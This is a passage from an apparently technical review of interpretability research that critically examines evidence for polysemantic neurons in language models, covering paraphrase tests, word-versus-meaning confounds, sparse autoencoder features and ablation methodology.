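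Constructs also share carriers. Each of the 169 carrier sets that Wilam analysed contains 5% of all neurons, so a neuron must belong to about eight sets on average. But some neurons belong to far more sets than others. At this threshold, the relation between constructs and neurons is many-to-many, since each construct has thousands of carriers and a typical carrier is shared by several constructs.

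The carriers also change as training continues. A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), followed the 169 constructs over two trillion tokens of training. Every construct's set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token, Wilam also tested the effect of removing carriers at the end of training. Removing the current carriers worsened the model's predictions more than removing random neurons did, but removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens did not. A neuron's role may therefore hold for only one version of a model.

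These results come from one model and from Python constructs, which a parser can identify exactly. Wilam argues that the method would also work for ordinary language, but that would require a list of concepts, a reliable way to tag them in text and a suitable control set. For "Peru's capital is Lima", it is not obvious what set B should contain.

### What passing and failing the test can show

Passing and failing the paraphrase test are not equally informative. If a neuron responds to one wording of a concept but not to another, and noise does not explain the difference, then the concept alone is not enough to activate it. This undermines premises 1 and 2, that the location responds to concept A and to concept B. A narrower claim may still be true, such as that the neuron responds to lending in sentences about banks. But two such claims would not show that the neuron responds to lending and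 riversides in general.

If a neuron responds to every wording, the result is consistent with the premises, but the neuron may be responding to anything the wordings share. The fixed group of high-scoring neurons that Balogh found shows how easily this happens. Suppose the method selects a neuron for 80% of prompts, whatever they are about. The neuron will then be selected for at least four of five wordings of a given fact about 74% of the time, and it will meet that threshold for both of two unrelated facts about 54% of the time. With eight such neurons, as in Balogh's test, any two facts would share about four on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model toward function words such as "the" and do not store facts at all.

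Wilam applied his method to two copies of OpenCoder-1.5B with random weights, which had learned nothing about Python. The profiles from the two draws still had a cosine of about 0.71. Fixed random weights respond to similar input in similar ways, so some neurons will recur whether or not the network represents the concept.

More varied wordings narrow down what a recurring neuron could be responding to, but how much depends on what varies. Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons for an entity persist across aliases, acronyms, misspellings and other languages. A neuron that responds to both "United Nations" and "UN" cannot depend on either string alone. It could still respond to international organizations in general, and ruling that out requires prompts about other organizations, since rewording the same name would not reveal it.

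## When neurons follow the word rather than its meaning

A neuron that detects only the word "bank" will pass the paraphrase test for both lending and riversides if every paraphrase contains that word. Adding more paraphrases that contain "bank" will not reveal the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to measure how much of the overlap between neurons arises this way.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

They compared a model's activations on pairs of sentences, where the key word could be the same or different and its sense could be the same or different. These examples are invented:

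| | Same sense | Different sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "She borrowed from a bank" / "The old bank refused the loan" | "She borrowed from a bank" / "He fished from the bank" |
| Different word | "She borrowed from a bank" / "She borrowed from a lender" | "She borrowed from a bank" / "The horse crossed the field" |

If neurons mainly follow meaning, the activations at "bank" and "lender" should be more alike than those at the two unrelated uses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa found the opposite in all nine models they tested. Pairs with the same word in the same sense were the most similar, followed by the same word in another sense, then synonyms, then unrelated words.

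The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of American texts from the 1960s in which people have labelled each word with its sense in WordNet, a database of English word senses and synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa started with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two well-attested senses. They excluded 31 verbs such as "be", "have" and "take", whose listed senses often reflect grammar more than meaning, and removed duplicate and very short sentences. This left 407 words, with 5 to 15 sentences for each sense and about 100 pairs per word for most conditions.

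The models range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and include two sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, BERT, and the related ELECTRA. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the study does not show how strong the effect is in current models.

Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison on three of the models, using Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, to check that the result did not depend on old texts. The same word in another sense again produced more overlap than a synonym did at every layer.

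### What R_lex measures

Ait Hou and Hwa combine the average similarity of the four kinds of pair into one number:

R_lex = (same word, other sense − synonym) / (same word, same sense − unrelated).

In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine is 0.117 between uses of the same word in different senses and 0.076 between synonyms. The difference is 0.041 and R_lex is 0.45, so the denominator of R_lex must be about 0.09. These cosines are small. Even two uses of a word in the same sense are only about 0.09 more similar than two unrelated words, and R_lex describes how that small difference is divided.

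It would be natural to read 0.45 as the share of the overlap that comes from the word, but the formula does not give that. Suppose that sharing a word adds w to the similarity of two sentences, that sharing a meaning adds m, and that the two effects simply add up. Then

R_lex = (w − m) / (w + m).

R_lex is zero when the word and the meaning matter equally, and negative when the meaning matters more. The word's share, w / (w + m), is (1 + R_lex) / 2, or about 73% for Llama 2 70B. This figure is rough because the two effects may not be additive. Ait Hou and Hwa also compute a version that replaces the synonym term with unrelated words. This version estimates the word's share directly, without synonyms.

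The word matters less in later layers. In GPT-2 small, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which corresponds to a drop in the word's share from about 87% to 65%. The table compares several models, along with the value of R_lex for their token embeddings, before any layer has processed the text:

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest value in any layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
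| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The decline is not always steady. ELECTRA's value is lowest in the middle of the network and rises to 0.54 in the last layer.

The embeddings are a useful baseline because a model looks up the same embedding for "bank" whatever the word means, so some similarity between its two senses is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that R_lex in the first layer exceeds this baseline in the models that read from left to right, and conclude that the MLP amplifies the effect of the word. But the excess is only 0.02 in GPT-2 small, and there is none in BERT or ELECTRA. By GPT-2's second layer, R_lex has fallen to 0.63, well below the baseline. Overall, the embeddings introduce a strong effect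 of the word, and the layers after them mostly weaken it.

Reading direction also complicates the comparison, because GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 process each token without using the text after it. Take the sentences "The bank refused the loan" and "The bank was muddy". They are identical up to and including "bank", so every neuron must have the same activation there, even one that would respond only to the financial sense given enough context. BERT and ELECTRA can use words on both sides and still show the effect, so missing context cannot be the whole explanation, but missing context probably inflates R_lex in the other seven models.

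### Related senses and imperfect synonyms

R_lex also assumes that two senses of a word have no meaning in common. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000), in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. "Bark" has two unrelated meanings, the sound a dog makes and the covering of a tree, which share a spelling by chance. "Twist" has several related senses, including a bend in a road and an unexpected ending to a story. People often disagree about which kind a word belongs to, and Rodd and colleagues suggest treating the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

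If a neuron fires for both senses of "twist", it may be responding to the shared idea of an unexpected turn rather than to the spelling. In that case, the comparison would wrongly attribute the overlap to the word. Related senses are also much more common than unrelated ones. *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions* (Hoffman and Woollams, 2015) cites an estimate that only 7% of English words have unrelated meanings. If that figure held for the SemCor words, only about 28 of the 407 would have unrelated meanings, as "bark" does.

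Ait Hou and Hwa used Wu-Palmer similarity to check that the senses they compared were far apart. The score is low when two senses share only a very general category in WordNet's hierarchy. The average was 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and no pair exceeded 0.22. This is reassuring for nouns, but 251 of the 407 words are verbs. WordNet divides verbs into many shallow hierarchies, so two verb senses can score low even when a reader would see an obvious connection.

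Synonyms cause the opposite problem, because they rarely mean exactly the same thing. A "lender" may be a person, for example, so "bank" and "lender" differ partly in meaning. The synonym pairs will therefore understate how much shared meaning contributes.

Usable synonyms also existed for only 251 of the 407 words. To test whether these words were typical, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much less similar two uses of a word become when its sense changes. They found no significant difference between words with and without synonyms. But this test keeps the word fixed, so it measures only the effect of meaning. The version of R_lex that needs no synonyms is a better check, and it changes across the layers in a similar way to the version that uses them.

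### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

So far, all of these figures describe whole layers. To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index (SSI). For a given word, this is the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses, divided by its typical variation within a sense:

SSI = |mean for sense A − mean for sense B| / pooled standard deviation.

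A neuron that averages 3 on financial banks and 1 on riverbanks, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has an SSI of 2.5. A neuron counts as sense-selective if its SSI is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of neurons are sense-selective in any layer of GPT-2, BERT or ELECTRA. In GPT-2 small, that is about 25 of 3,072 neurons.

An SSI of 2 is a very strict threshold, so the other 99% do not necessarily respond to the word alone. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as the conventional threshold for a large effect, but the usual convention, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, is 0.8. A neuron with an SSI of 1 misses the threshold but still carries a good deal of information about the sense, so it does not respond to the word alone. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubles the number of sense-selective neurons.

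The index is also unreliable for words with few sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is unrelated to a word's sense and follows a normal distribution. Its SSI will exceed 2 about 0.03% of the time with ten sentences per sense, but about 1.3% of the time with five. The second rate is higher than the average share of neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa found to be sense-selective, so for the words with the least data, many of the sense-selective neurons could be false positives.

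Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify a word's sense from the activations of each group of neurons. The classifiers were over 90% accurate with sense-selective neurons but only 41.9% accurate with sense-blind ones. The definition of sense-selective neurons nearly guarantees the first result. A single neuron with an SSI of 2 can classify about 84% of sentences correctly if its activations are normally distributed, and several such neurons should do better.

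The second result is odd, since guessing between two senses should be right half the time. A likely cause is leave-one-out testing, where the researcher trains a classifier on all examples except one, predicts that one, and repeats this for every example. With ten sentences per sense, leaving out a financial sentence leaves nine financial ones and ten about rivers. A classifier that has found no real pattern will lean toward the majority, which is always the wrong sense. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated this on random data in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, averaged 0.23 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. They corrected the bias by also removing one training example of the opposite class each time.

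An accuracy of 41.9% is therefore compatible with sense-blind neurons carrying no usable information, but there may also have been too few sentences to find it. If 100 independent neurons each had an SSI of 0.4, all of them would count as sense-blind, yet together they would identify the sense almost perfectly. No classifier could learn to combine them reliably from about twenty examples.

Ait Hou and Hwa also removed neurons from GPT-2 to see whether the model relies on them. They measured how often it gave more probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank and "shore" for a riverbank:

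| Neurons removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73% |
| Sense-selective | About 65% |
| Sense-blind | Over 72% |

This is better evidence than the classifier results, because a neuron can carry information that the model never uses. It suggests that the model uses at least some of the sense-selective neurons to distinguish meanings. For ten words, removing these neurons from one layer was also 5 to 72 times as specific to the intended sense as removing sense-blind neurons.

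However, the effects are small. Removing about 150 neurons changed perplexity by less than 3 points, and removing random neurons also changed it. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore base their argument mainly on the order of the four kinds of pair.

A more basic limitation is that a neuron can have a low SSI without following the word. A neuron that responds to both lending and riversides will have similar activations for the two senses of "bank", and therefore a low SSI. So will a neuron that fires on all nouns. Distinguishing these neurons from one that detects the word "bank" requires sentences without that word.

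### Feature 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa looked for the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into units that are easier to interpret. They studied two autoencoders that other researchers had trained on GPT-2's residual stream, one with about 32,000 units and the other with about 128,000. They counted a unit as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. They counted it as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation.

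| GPT-2 layer | Sense-blind share, 32,000 units | Sense-blind share, 128,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 24% | 26% |
| 8 | 18% | 22% |
| 11 | 29% | 26% |

Quadrupling the autoencoder's size made almost no difference to how much its units blended senses, so the blending is probably not caused by having too few units to give each sense its own.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the word used in the same sense in half the pairs and in different senses in the other half, and checked whether the same SAE unit was most active in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, the most active unit distinguished senses better from about the sixth layer onward than in earlier layers.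 For "space", for example, one unit promoted words such as "shuttle" and "gravity", and another promoted "occupied" and "Layout".

The two results are compatible. According to Ait Hou and Hwa, a word activates between 15 and 34 units on average, depending on the layer and the autoencoder, so the most active unit can be specific to one sense while several others are not. Different top units are also weak evidence on their own that an autoencoder separates senses. Minegishi and colleagues found that an autoencoder with random activations gets the best possible score for separating senses, because its top unit nearly always differs between two uses of a word, and that it fails only on pairs where the sense is the same.

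In Ait Hou and Hwa's study, feature 5132 of the smaller autoencoder is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, so it cannot be following one particular word. It also fires on 47.5% of inputs, which suggests that it appears sense-blind simply because it fires so often.

A unit that fired at random on 47.5% of sentences, always with the same strength, would not be responding to words or meanings. Yet with ten sentences per sense, for about half the words it would fire in more than 30% of the sentences for each sense, at similar rates. It would therefore count as sense-blind for about 200 of the 407 words. The observed 232 is not much higher.

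Real units that fire this often are unlikely to be random, though. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE units that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others depend on the token's part of speech, and a unit that responds to verbs in general would respond to most of the 251 verbs in Ait Hou and Hwa's list regardless of their sense.

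Sun and colleagues also found units that seem to follow whatever a passage is mainly about. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Such a unit has no fixed meaning that could be blended with others. Feature 5132 could belong to any of these groups. Comparing its activations on the 407 words with those on other text would help identify which.

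### How much apparent polysemanticity the word explains

Ait Hou and Hwa show convincingly that a shared word can make neurons look polysemantic, but it is much less clear how often this happens. They report a confound ratio of 57% but caution that it applies only to inputs with ambiguous words. The figure therefore does not mean that 57% of neurons described as polysemantic are really responding to a word rather than its meaning. A shared word cannot explain, for example, the neuron in the Pythia study by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues that fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

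The effect on individual neurons is also modest. Even in a test built around ambiguous words, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic changed category when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words. Shared words do not explain why the rest were flagged, though some may have been flagged for another reason, such as firing on nearly everything.

Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the word's effect lies in a small number of directions that can be removed from the activations. In GPT-2, removing 20 of 3,072 directions lowered R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 made it negative, and they conclude that this eliminates the problem. But a negative value only means that a shared meaning now contributes more than a shared word, which could still contribute a great deal.

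Their figures for this experiment are also inconsistent. They report that removing 50 directions reduces the gap in similarity between other-sense pairs and synonym pairs from 0.119 to −0.028. They also say that the similarity of other-sense pairs rises by 0.031 and that of synonym pairs falls by 0.116, but those changes would widen the gap to 0.266. The figures agree only if the similarity of other-sense pairs falls and that of synonym pairs rises by those amounts.

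In their tests, filtering out these directions made it easier to identify a word's sense from the activations and made edits to a model's knowledge more selective. Someone editing what a model has learned about riverbanks would not want to change what it predicts about loans, so the distinction can matter even if it affects a minority of neurons.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that researchers should account for shared words before attributing the remaining overlap to superposition. They say explicitly that they do not deny superposition exists, and the evidence above does not count against it.

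### What a paraphrase set needs

A set of paraphrases needs two additions to deal with this problem: synonyms that replace the key word, and sentences that use the key word in another sense. Either one alone can mislead. Here is how four kinds of neuron would respond to sentences about lending and riversides:

| Sentence | Detects "bank" | Represents lending | Serves lending and riversides | Fires on nearly everything |
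| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank that lends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bank of a river | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lender, without "bank" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A riverside, without "bank" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A horse in a field | No | No | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, a neuron that detects the word looks the same as one that responds to both concepts. The next two rows separate these cases, which is why the test needs synonyms for both senses. The last row identifies neurons that fire regardless of the text's topic.

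The other sense should be unrelated to the first. One way to do this is to take the two senses from separate dictionary entries. *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* notes that one dictionary has two entries for "bank", each with six senses. A financial institution and a riverbank come from different entries, so they suit the test. Two senses from the financial entry would be a poor choice because a neuron could respond to what they have in common.

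In models that process text from left to right, the key word should come after the words that determine its meaning. "After wading across the river, he sat on the bank" works better than "The bank was muddy after the river flooded". Using ten or more sentences per sense would also greatly reduce the number of neurons that appear selective by chance.

When a researcher starts from the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether those texts share a word and, if they do, testing the neuron on that word's other senses. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies a similar rule to SAE units. It counts a unit as representing a concept only if the concept is the best explanation for at least six of ten texts that strongly activate the unit. The unit fails if wording alone, such as a fixed phrase or a name, is enough to explain its activations.

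Some words have no good synonym. Ait Hou and Hwa found none for 156 of their 407 words. In multilingual models, translations can often be used instead, because meanings that share a spelling in English by chance usually have different translations. French uses "banque" for the institution and "rive" for the side of a river. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both senses but for neither French word is probably following the English word. One that also fires for "banque" and "rive", but not for unrelated French words, is a much better candidate for representing both concepts.

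## Whether removing a shared neuron affects both concepts

A neuron that fires on text about lending and riversides, with or without the word "bank", may still have no effect on the model's predictions about either. It affects them only if something later in the model responds to the direction of the neuron's output column and nothing else cancels that column's contribution.

Balogh reports an extreme case in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. On the 11% of tokens where a group of five neurons is most active, the group supplies 54% of the size of the layer's output, but setting all five to zero raises the model's perplexity by only 0.2%, from 31.79 to 31.86. Setting ten other neurons to zero raises perplexity by 1.3%, although they supply only 23% of the output on the same tokens.

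A researcher has to intervene on a neuron to find out whether the model uses it. The usual method is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero or its average and checking what the model then does worse.

### The causal test

Suppose concepts A and B share a set of neurons. The researcher ablates the set and measures the model's performance on A, on B and on an unrelated concept. Ablating a random set of neurons shows how much damage to expect from ablation alone. In the table, "large" means clearly larger than with the random set:

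| Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on the unrelated concept | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Large | Small | The neurons contribute to both A and B |
| Large | Large | Large | The neurons have a general function, or the ablation damaged the whole model |
| Large | Small | Small | The neurons contribute only to A |
| Small | Small | Small | The model does not use the neurons, or other components compensate |

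Only the first row supports polysemanticity, and only if A and B are unrelated and no broader concept covers both. Using several unrelated concepts as controls helps, because neurons that serve lending, riversides and horses would seem to have a general function if horses were the only control.

Ait Hou and Hwa found the pattern in the third row for neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank". Removing these neurons raised perplexity on sentences about financial institutions but not on sentences about riverbanks.

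The random set matters because almost any removal does some harm. In one condition of *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing hidden-state units chosen for their role in syntax lowered grammatical accuracy by almost exactly as much as removing random ones. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found a clearer difference in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most to it. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across the seven models.

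The random set should also resemble the set being tested. If the chosen neurons are highly active and the random ones are barely active, removing the chosen ones will do more damage even if they have nothing to do with the concept. Neurons chosen for other concepts by the same method make a fairer comparison.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares removing the parts of a model attributed to a task with removing the parts attributed to another task, for six tasks that include addition and logic. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing another task's parts did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another. When the parts were single MLP neurons, removing the task's own did far more damage.

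*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports similar specificity in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It covers 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers intervened on the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

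Tasks in different domains still shared 3.0% of these neurons, while random sets of that size would share at most about 0.1%. But the researchers intervened on each task's whole set, so the 2.5% loss could come from neurons outside the overlap and does not show that the shared neurons serve both domains.

Removing only the shared neurons would be a more direct test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for attention heads and whole layers, but not for neurons, because the tasks shared almost no neurons under its strict criterion, which required a neuron to be present in every example of both tasks.

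*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) ablates neurons shared between languages rather than concepts. Removing the neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese substantially lowered performance in both. Removing those shared by French and Spanish had only a marginal effect, because they made up a smaller part of each language's neurons. However, Chinese and Japanese are a poor example of unrelated concepts, since their writing systems share many characters.

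### How ablation can mislead

A neuron's activation is its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads, notes that setting a component to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the deviation.

The choice between zeroing a neuron and setting it to its typical value matters most for neurons that are always active. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on all text. It carries almost no information, but later layers have adapted to the residual stream containing about five times the neuron's output column. Zeroing the neuron could harm predictions on every subject and make it seem to have an important general function, while setting it to 5 would change almost nothing.

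Mean ablation can also hide a neuron's effect on two concepts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on texts about lending or riversides and 0 on all other text. If the researcher computes the average only from texts on those two topics, the average is 4 and the ablation changes nothing on them. The average should therefore come from a broad sample of text.

The main experiments in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* use a third option, replacing each activation with its value on a slightly different prompt, such as a sum with one number changed. This isolates activity that depends on the change, but it can miss a neuron that contributes to addition in general and is equally active for both sums. The paper reports similar results with zero and mean ablation, so its conclusion depends less on the choice of method.

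Other components can compensate for a missing neuron. Chen and colleagues found groups of neurons that could each produce the right answer without the others, so removing one group had little effect. If removing a neuron has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

Removing a single neuron seldom changes a model's answer. Balogh found that zeroing one neuron that fires on most tokens changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Accuracy is a particularly insensitive measure. If ablation lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 4 to 3, its probability falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, but the answer stays the same. Averages can also obscure effects. Removing Balogh's five neurons raised perplexity by 0.2% overall, but it raised perplexity by 2.4% where the next token is hard to predict and lowered it by 0.4% where the next token is easy to predict.

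Researchers often remove many neurons at once to get a measurable effect. Suppose 50 of 100 removed neurons serve only lending and the other 50 serve only riversides. Removing all 100 would harm both concepts, even though none of the neurons is polysemantic. A group result supports a claim about individual neurons only if removing smaller subsets also affects both concepts.

### Removing the neurons for a relation

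In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the neurons for one relation affects other relations. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 12 relations such as a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation.

For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and four times as many prompts about other relations. They scored each neuron by how well its average output distinguished the two groups and selected the top 3,000. Then they set these neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts for each relation.

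Their unusually broad definition of a neuron counts every output of the three weight matrices in each MLP layer, for a total of 835,584 in the 7B model. Two of the matrices each produce a value for every hidden neuron, and the model combines the two values, so each hidden neuron counts twice. The third matrix produces the layer's output coordinates, which make up about 16% of the total. The reply to the change-of-basis objection does not cover these coordinates, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately.

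Removing a relation's neurons clearly lowered accuracy on most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Some relations were much more sensitive than others. In the 7B model, removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of questions about occupations after losing 50,000 neurons.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the relation itself, since the new facts had different subjects. But the prompts for a relation also had the same wording, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording. This is less likely because removing neurons found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too. In the 13B model, however, removing the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but not in German.

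The effects on other relations went in both directions:

| Neurons removed | Relation tested | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's professional sport | The position they play | Worse | Worse |
| A star's constellation | A landmark's continent | Worse | Worse |
| A company's chief executive | Its headquarters | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| A landmark's country | Its continent | Better | Worse |

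Liu and colleagues call it "versatility" when removing one relation's neurons harms another relation. Constellations and continents come closest to an unrelated pair, but Liu and colleagues suggest that both involve location. If they are right, a broader concept explains the effect, and premise 5 fails.

The relations for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons each. But the two relations are very similar, and the prompts that Liu and colleagues used to find the neurons involve many of the same people. The subjects hardly overlapped for most other pairs, such as occupation and sports position, which still share 297 neurons, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Liu and colleagues note that a large overlap does not always mean that removing one relation's neurons strongly affects the other.

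These cross-relation results don't show that any single neuron serves two relations, because each experiment removed all 3,000 neurons together. Small changes are also unreliable because each relation had only 50 test facts. Liu and colleagues report each change as a share of the original accuracy, which can make it look larger. If a model originally answered 10 of the 50 questions correctly, one more correct answer would count as a 10% improvement.

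Liu and colleagues found that the 7B model answered questions about a person's mother better when they removed the neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations. They call this interference. For example, a neuron that helps the model name a company's chief executive might also push it toward the wrong person when the question is about someone's mother. Such a neuron would meet the definition by Barez and colleagues, which requires only that interventions change the model's behaviour on both concepts. But it would be odd to say that the neuron serves the mother relation, since the model answers those questions better without it.

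Removing neurons in smaller groups can give misleading results. In the 7B model, Liu and colleagues found 103 questions that the model still answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000, just 25 of those answers changed. The other 78 changed only when they removed both groups. Each group may have compensated for the loss of the other, or their effects may simply have added up, with neither large enough alone to change the answer.

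### Neurons with a general function

A neuron can affect many unrelated facts without representing any of them. Balogh argues that this is true of eight neurons he found when he applied the knowledge-neuron method to the last layer of GPT-2 small. Each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of his 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

When Balogh set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. If the neurons stored the facts, one would expect the probability to fall.

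Balogh argues that these neurons push the model toward function words such as "the" and "in", so removing them lets through the fact that attention has already supplied. The push helps in ordinary text, where the next word is often a function word. Zeroing 20 neurons that he assigns to this mechanism raised perplexity by 2.1%. He describes them as routing signals that adjust the prediction according to context, rather than as stores of facts.

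Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. None of the five attempts made the model answer with the first country's capital, and the probability of that answer changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He treats this as an illustration because there were so few cases.

The rise of 8 points is puzzling because a positive attribution score should mean that the neuron helps the correct answer. Removing 20 neurons together could have the opposite effect if they interact strongly, or the top 20 may have included neurons with large negative scores, which the original method excludes. Balogh does not say whether he ranked neurons by signed score or by absolute size.

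His evidence comes from a single-author preprint and covers one small model, one layer and 20 prompts. He found no comparable group of neurons in the earlier layers of GPT-2 small, and he leaves open whether his explanation applies to BERT, where Dai and colleagues developed the method. Their results make it doubtful that it does. In BERT, zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons made the correct answer less likely, and facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons. A fixed group of general-purpose neurons would have produced much more overlap.

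An older study of BERT suggests a different kind of general function. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, using pairs such as the grammatical "those horses" and the ungrammatical "that horses". One neuron recurred for all the noun pairs with "these" or "those", and another for most pairs with "this" or "that".

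Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that Niu and colleagues had not used to find it. It made most singular words more likely and had little effect on words that go with either. But it made "scattered" less likely, although the singular "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur with plurals rather than a rule of grammar.

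The effects were too small to change many answers. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues conclude that the method finds patterns in how the model chooses words, which they do not consider knowledge. Their results show that passing the method's filter is not enough to establish that a neuron contributes to a particular fact, though they do not rule out that some neurons do.

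Niu and colleagues list five neurons in GPT-2 small for masculine agreement, as in the choice of "himself" over "herself". Three of them (1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are also among Balogh's eight. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons promote function words and that both tasks are sensitive to this. It is simpler than the conclusion a researcher could easily draw from the overlap, that the neurons serve both European capitals and masculine pronouns.

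### One function or several concepts

Testing more subjects helps distinguish a neuron with one general function from a neuron that serves several concepts, because a general-purpose neuron should affect nearly every subject tested. But some general functions apply only in certain contexts. The plural neuron, for example, might matter for horses and loans but not for a single riverbank, so a small test could make it look polysemantic.

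It is more informative to write down the proposed function and test what it predicts. Compare a neuron that promotes function words with one that supports predictions about lending and riversides. If each is active on the text in question, removing it should change the probability of the correct next word as follows:

| Correct next word | Without the function-word neuron | Without the lending-and-riversides neuron |
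| --- | --- | --- |
| "the", in text about lending | Falls | Changes little |
| "loan", in text about lending | Rises | Falls |
| "shore", in text about a river | Rises | Falls |
| "saddle", in text about horses | Rises | Changes little |

The effect of removing the first neuron depends on the kind of word, regardless of subject, while the effect of removing the second depends on the subject. Removing either neuron affects performance on both lending and riversides, so measuring only whether performance changes, without the direction and size of the change, would miss this difference.

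For neurons in the last MLP layer, the output column provides another check, because after this layer the model only rescales the residual stream and converts it into scores for the next token. A neuron with a positive activation therefore promotes the same tokens whatever the text is about, though by different amounts. If its output column promotes "the", "in" and "and", the neuron plausibly has a general function. If the column promotes "loan" and "shore" but few other words, the neuron is a better candidate for serving both concepts. Other neurons would then have to suppress "shore" in text about lending.

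This check is less conclusive in earlier layers, because later layers can respond differently to the same output column depending on what else is in the residual stream. A middle-layer neuron could help produce "loan" in one context and "shore" in another without directly promoting either word.

In multilingual models, whether removing a shared neuron affects one concept or several can depend on what counts as a concept. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares neurons that several languages share with neurons specific to one language. Removing either kind had similar effects in earlier models, but in recent models the shared neurons matter much more and seem to work independently of language. A neuron that helps recall the same fact in ten languages has one function, but it looks highly polysemantic if each language counts as a concept.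 Comparing the errors that removing a neuron causes in each language would help show whether it does the same job in all of them or a different job in each.

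## From polysemantic neurons to superposition

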